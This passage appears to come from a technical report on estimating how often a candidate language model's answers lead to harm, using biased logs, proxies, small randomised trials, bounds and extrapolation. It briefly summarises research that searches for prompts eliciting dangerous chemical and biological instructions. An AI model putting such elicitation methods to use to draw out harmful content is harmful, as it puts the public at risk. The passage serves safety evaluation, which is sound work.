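An analyst can examine the proxies before looking at any harm labels. With binary proxies, the main figure to report is $\delta_W$ among full answers, with its confidence interval. If that interval includes zero, the analyst probably can't get a useful upper limit on the harm rate from the log, and should say so even if the Wald interval looks informative. For proxies with more values, the analyst can report the estimated singular values and how much the estimate changes with the penalty.

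The report should give the Wald interval alongside a confidence set that can become very wide, such as the combined set above. If the two are similar, weak proxies are probably not distorting the Wald interval much. If they differ, the report should state the lower and upper limits separately. For the 40%/10% pair, a fair summary would be "at least 3.0 per 10,000, with no upper limit from these logs", which might be enough to stop a release.

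None of these sets allows for invalid proxies unless the analyst builds that in. Based on Lee's approach, the analyst could allow for a direct effect of $Z$ on harm by choosing the largest plausible effect and reporting the limits for every effect up to that size. The analyst should do the same for errors that the two proxies share. Slight changes in the rate of shared false alarms moved the earlier estimate between 3.8 and 12.3 per 10,000, and a larger log wouldn't narrow that range.

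## Other ways to get the number: small experiments, bounds and extrapolation

A developer who doesn't trust the available proxies can randomly assign some users to the candidate and count the harms. Intent then doesn't affect which model a user gets, so the harm rate in the candidate's group is an unbiased estimate of $V(\pi)$. But the trial may cause some of the harm the developer wants to prevent. Other data may help keep the trial small.

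### An experiment, a replay and a log

Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data. Replay shows what each model would write in each stored context. A small randomised experiment shows how outcomes depend on what users read. The logs supply many more outcomes, but these are biased.

Let $M$ be the text that a model writes, and $r(x,m)$ the average outcome in the experiment among users who received text $m$ in context $x$. The main theorem gives the value of model $k$ as

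$$V_k=\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{M\sim k(\cdot\mid X)}\big[r(X,M)\big]$$

The logs don't appear in this formula. They can make the estimate more precise, but it would be valid without them. The theorem requires five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Replay reproduces what a model would write in deployment, and the experiment covers the same range of texts.
- A given text has the same effect on a given user in the logs, in the experiment and after release.
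- For a given context and model, the text is unrelated to intent, which restricts the theorem to a single round.
- The contexts in the experiment represent the traffic that the developer cares about.

Random assignment makes the choice of model unrelated to intent, and under the fourth assumption the text is unrelated to intent too. The people who received a given text in the experiment are therefore typical of everyone with that context, so $r(x,m)$ is a fair score for that text. Replay shows how often the model would write each text, and the average of the scores, weighted by those frequencies, is the model's value.

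For a model that took part in the experiment, a plain average of its outcomes is unbiased, even for conversations of many turns. Replay can make the estimate more precise, because an outcome from one model also helps to score other models that write similar texts. For the same reason, the developer should be able to score a new model without another experiment if its texts resemble those already tested. This resemblance is least likely for a more capable model, which may write instructions that no earlier model could.

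### Six ways of using the logs

Jin and Syrgkanis compare six estimators of the scoring rule $r$. In the first test, 20 models summarised 48 news articles, and a language model graded every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. The researchers defined four types of user who weigh these qualities differently. They then built artificial logs, in which a user's type could influence which model they used, and artificial experiments, in which it could not.

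Each estimator was used to recommend a model for each article. Its regret is how far the recommended model's score falls below the best model's. The last column shows how much higher each estimator's regret was than the best estimator's in the same setting, averaged over 48 settings.

| Estimator | Use of the logs | Use of the experiment | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Only | None | Fits the scoring rule | 8.8% |
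| OBS-Only | Fit the scoring rule | None | 7.9% |
| Representation-EXP | Teach a compact summary of each text | Fits the scoring rule to the summary | 77.6% |
| Grounded | Fit a first scoring rule | Fits a correction to it | 7.9% |
| CVCI | Pooled with the experiment | Also sets the weight on the logs | 4.8% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fit a first rule, then help to correct it | Sets the weight on the logs in the correction | 24.0% |

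Pooling did best on average, but the experiment alone caught up as randomised outcomes were added. With 2,000 log records, the experiment-only estimator's regret fell from 0.0170 with 20 randomised outcomes to 0.0121 with 200, slightly below the 0.0128 of the best estimator that used the logs. In another test with a much steeper score, closer to pass or fail, regret rose for all four estimators compared, and the experiment alone had the lowest. A harm label is pass or fail, so this result is some reason to doubt that biased logs would help much.

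The second test used candidate patches for real software problems. The score combined a patch's size, locality and focus with whether it fixed the problem. A compact summary based on statistics about the patches worked well when the fix had little weight in the score. Once that weight passed about 0.25, estimators that used logged outcomes directly did better, because the statistics were poor predictors of whether a patch worked. A safety team could make the same mistake by learning a summary of conversations from plentiful labels such as user ratings, since the summary might leave out the details that make an answer dangerous.

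None of these outcomes was rare. The summarisation test included experiments with 800 outcomes, which would contain about 0.5 harms on average at a rate of 6 per 10,000 conversations. The test's most accurate estimates of a model's overall value were typically off by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 200 per 10,000.

### What a million logs are worth

To decide between proxies and a trial, a developer can calculate how many randomised conversations would give the same precision as the log. If the candidate fully answers everyone in the trial, the variance per conversation is $V(1-V)$, or about 0.0006. Dividing this by the variance per logged record gives the number of randomised conversations that are worth one logged record. An earlier table lists the variance per logged record for each pair of proxies.

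| Proxies | Randomised conversations worth one million logs | Expected harms in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 10% | 101,000 | 60 |
| 40% / 10% | 14,000 | 8 |
| 20% / 10% | 215 | 0.1 |

The variance formula is unreliable for the weakest pair, so 215 is only a rough figure. But a trial of that size would have an 88% chance of recording no harm, which gives an idea of how little information such a log contains.

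As harmful intent gets rarer, it takes more logs to match the precision of one randomised conversation. Suppose users with harmful intent were a hundred times rarer, and full answers to everyone else were a hundred times less likely to lead to harm, so that the harm rate fell to 6 per million. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% would then require 6.2 billion logs with the 70%/10% proxies, or 17 million randomised conversations.

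But that trial would still involve about 100 harms, as would any trial with 10% precision, no matter how rare the harm is. A company might accept this for minor fraud, but nobody should accept it for deaths.

### Limiting the harm from a trial

The trial that matches the 70%/10% log would involve about 60 harms. The old model would have contributed to about 19 in the same conversations, so the trial would add about 41. These extra harms would be a small part of the total if the company later released the candidate anyway, but if the trial persuaded it not to, they would have happened only because of the trial.

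The developer could reduce this number by experimenting only where the log lacks data. The log already shows what happens when users whom the old policy would answer get full answers. It doesn't show the harm rate for full answers to the 10.7% whom the old policy would refuse, which is 38 per 10,000 in the running example. To measure that rate, the developer could let the old policy make its decision, then override a random sample of its refusals. Together with a million logs, about 7,700 overrides would match the precision of the larger trial, with about 29 extra harms instead of 41.

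This deliberately gives answers to people the safeguards had singled out, which will look worse than an ordinary trial, although the ordinary trial would answer about 10,800 such people. The shortcut works only if the old model's full answers are as dangerous as the candidate's, which holds by assumption in the running example but is doubtful for a more capable model.

A stopping rule can also limit the number of harms in a trial. Suppose the developer only wants to know whether the true rate is higher than the unadjusted 2.1 per 10,000. They could plan for 20,000 conversations and stop at the ninth harm. A candidate with a rate of 2.1 would reach nine harms about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 6.0 about 84% of the time. The trial would never involve more than nine harms if the developer learned of each one immediately. Reports of fraud or burglary may take weeks, though, so the developer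 would have to enrol users slowly enough for the reports to keep up.

### Bounds from a limit on hidden intent

Without a trial or a pair of valid proxies, a developer can still calculate the range of harm rates consistent with the log. If they assume nothing about the refused users, the candidate's rate could be anywhere from 1.9 to 1,072 per 10,000, because full answers might have led none of those users to cause harm, or all of them.

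Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, also find that such ranges tend to be uninformative. When they compare an old policy with a new one, they narrow the range by cancelling the uncertainty about people both would refuse. That doesn't help here, because the candidate refuses nobody.

The marginal sensitivity model narrows the range by limiting how strongly hidden intent could have influenced the old policy. Let $e(x)$ be the share of users with context $x$ who got full answers, and $e(x,u)$ the share among those with intent $u$. The model assumes that

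$$\frac1\Lambda\le\frac{e(x,u)/\{1-e(x,u)\}}{e(x)/\{1-e(x)\}}\le\Lambda$$

Learning a user's intent would change the odds of a full answer by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda=1$, intent had no influence.

In the running example, the odds of a full answer were 8.35 to 1 for all users and 0.25 to 1 for those with harmful intent, so $\Lambda$ must be at least 33.4. With $\Lambda$ set to 33.4, the correct weight for any full answer lies between 1.004 and 5. Giving all 189 logged harms the lowest weight, and then the highest, produces a range of 1.9 to 9.5 per 10,000, which includes the true rate of 6.0.

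This is the narrowest range the assumption allows, according to the formulas in Dorn and Guo's *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021). An earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya would give 0.4 to 10.5, because it allows combinations of weights that contradict the data. Its lower limit is impossible, since the old model's full answers alone produced 1.9 harms per 10,000 conversations. Dorn and Guo's formulas cover yes-or-no outcomes, but their guarantees for finite samples require continuous outcomes.

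A range of 1.9 to 9.5 per 10,000 would settle the release decision if the highest acceptable rate were 1 or 10, but not if it were 5. Calculating the range also requires knowing $\Lambda$, which we can't learn from the log. With $\Lambda=10$, the range is 1.9 to 4.2, which excludes the true rate. With $\Lambda=100$, it is 1.9 to 24.5.

According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose $\Lambda$ from their prior beliefs, but can calibrate it against credible bounds from another method. For example, the combined confidence set for the 70%/10% proxies had an upper limit of 8.8 per 10,000, which corresponds to a $\Lambda$ of about 30. But a developer who trusts that set has little need for the sensitivity model.

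A more practical approach is to start from the highest acceptable harm rate, here 5 per 10,000. With a single context, the upper bound equals the old harm rate of 1.9 per 10,000 divided by the lowest rate at which the old policy fully answered any kind of user. That lowest rate must be at least 38% to keep the bound at or below 5 per 10,000. Engineers who know the old safeguards may be able to say whether the safeguards ever refused a group of users more than 62% of the time. In the running example, the safeguards refused 80% of users with harmful intent, so an accurate answer would not support a release.

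### Bounds from one proxy

Some bounds use a proxy instead of a limit on the influence of intent. Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, need only one, and they don't require completeness. For a valid $W$ and a single context, the main bounds are

$$\frac{P(Y=1,A=1)}{\max_w P(A=1\mid W=w)}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]\;\le\;\frac{P(Y=1,A=1)}{\min_w P(A=1\mid W=w)}$$

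The old policy fully answered 89.8% of users with $W=0$ and 85.4% of those with $W=1$, so the range is 2.1 to 2.2 per 10,000. The true rate is 6.0, so this narrow range could falsely reassure a developer. A similar bound that uses only $Z$ gives 2.0 to 2.8, which also excludes the true rate.

Both bounds fail because they assume that the bridge is never negative. For $W$, that requires the proxy to equal 1 at least 500 times as often among users with harmful intent as among others, because a full answer is 500 times as dangerous when given to a user with harmful intent. The usual proxy equals 1 only 7 times as often. A proxy that equals 1 for 60% of users with harmful intent and 0.1% of others would meet the requirement and give a correct range of 2.1 to 6.3.

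The condition for $Z$ is easier to meet because it depends on how differently the old policy treated the two groups, and a factor of 36 would be enough. The 30%/0.1% proxy meets it, but its range is 2.1 to 23.5.

For outcomes that can be negative, Ghassami and colleagues add a correction that depends on the bridge's lowest possible value, and the same correction works here. Suppose investigations show that $W$ flags 10% of ordinary users and at least 40% of those with harmful intent, and that a full answer has at most a 5% chance of leading to harm. The outcome bridge then can't fall below −0.017, and the corrected range is 1.9 to 9.9 per 10,000. This range is about as wide as the one from the sensitivity model, but it relies on evidence about the proxy rather than evidence about the old safeguards, so a developer could use whichever evidence is better.

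A single proxy can sometimes give an exact answer. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) proves this for a hidden cause with a finite number of values, provided the proxy satisfies the completeness condition described earlier.

In the running example, an analyst who knew that $W$ equals 1 for exactly 70% of one group and 10% of the other could work out how many users, full answers and harms belong to each group. Reweighting would then give 6.0 per 10,000. But if they used a false-positive rate of 9.9% instead of 10%, the estimate would drop to 4.3. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would require investigating about 90,000 accounts.

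### Extrapolating rare behaviour

Another line of research tries to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt which seems safe may still produce a harmful response once in thousands of attempts. They call the probability that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. The method has four steps:

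1. Estimate $p$ for each of a few hundred test prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score among many more prompts.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has $10^{-3}$. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks in size by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, so it would be $-2.25$ for 10,000 prompts and $-1.69$ for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

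Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 prompts were used to predict for 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

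The team also forecast the chance that up to 500,000 prompts, with one response each, would produce at least one harmful output. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Such forecasts are useful as a warning but far too imprecise to distinguish a harm rate of 2 per 10,000 from one of 6 per 10,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes such hand-made stand-ins as a limitation, and uses its more efficient sampling to forecast average and worst-case harm on new prompts. It also finds that innocent rewording can change a prompt's probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. This matters because Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution,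 and don't study what happens when users adapt.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model so that forecasts of its extreme risk scores are more accurate.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare behaviour in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, and generate variations whose responses are at least as severe. They then repeat this with a higher severity threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method estimated how often models produce extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. But its prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

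Like the replay that Williams and colleagues tested, all these methods measure what a model writes, not what users do with it. In the running example, the candidate always answers every prompt in full, and harm is rare because few of the people asking intend it. The methods therefore have no rare model behaviour to forecast.

### Choosing between the routes

If the old system's reasons for each response are on record, reweighting the logs by those reasons is the valid option that takes the least effort. If they aren't, a trial among users whom the old policy would refuse relies least on guesses about intent. Bounds are worth calculating first because they take little effort and may show that a trial is unnecessary.

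| Route | Data needed | Main untestable assumption | When harm is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by recorded reasons | Logs with every signal the old policy used | Nothing else links intent to the response | Precision depends on a few heavily weighted harms |
| Proximal estimation | Large logs with two proxies | Only intent links the proxies to each other | Data needed can grow with the inverse square of the harm rate |
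| Replay with a grader | Stored contexts | The grader assumes the right share of harmful users | Misses outputs too rare for the sample, and never observes users' acts |
| Randomised trial | New conversations with the candidate | Users will behave the same way after release | 10% precision takes about 100 harms at any rate |
| Trial, replay and logs | A smaller trial, stored contexts and optional logs | The text is unrelated to intent, given the context and model | Sharing outcomes between models helps, but the trial may still see no harm |
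| Sensitivity bounds | Logs | A limit on how far intent influenced the old policy | The ratio of upper to lower bound need not grow, but sampling error does |
| One-proxy bounds | Logs with one proxy | The proxy is valid and its bridge stays above a known limit | Ruling out a negative bridge gets harder as ordinary users become safer |
| Extrapolation | Repeated responses to hundreds of prompts | The trend continues among many more prompts | Suits rare outputs, with errors of tenfold or more, but not users' acts |
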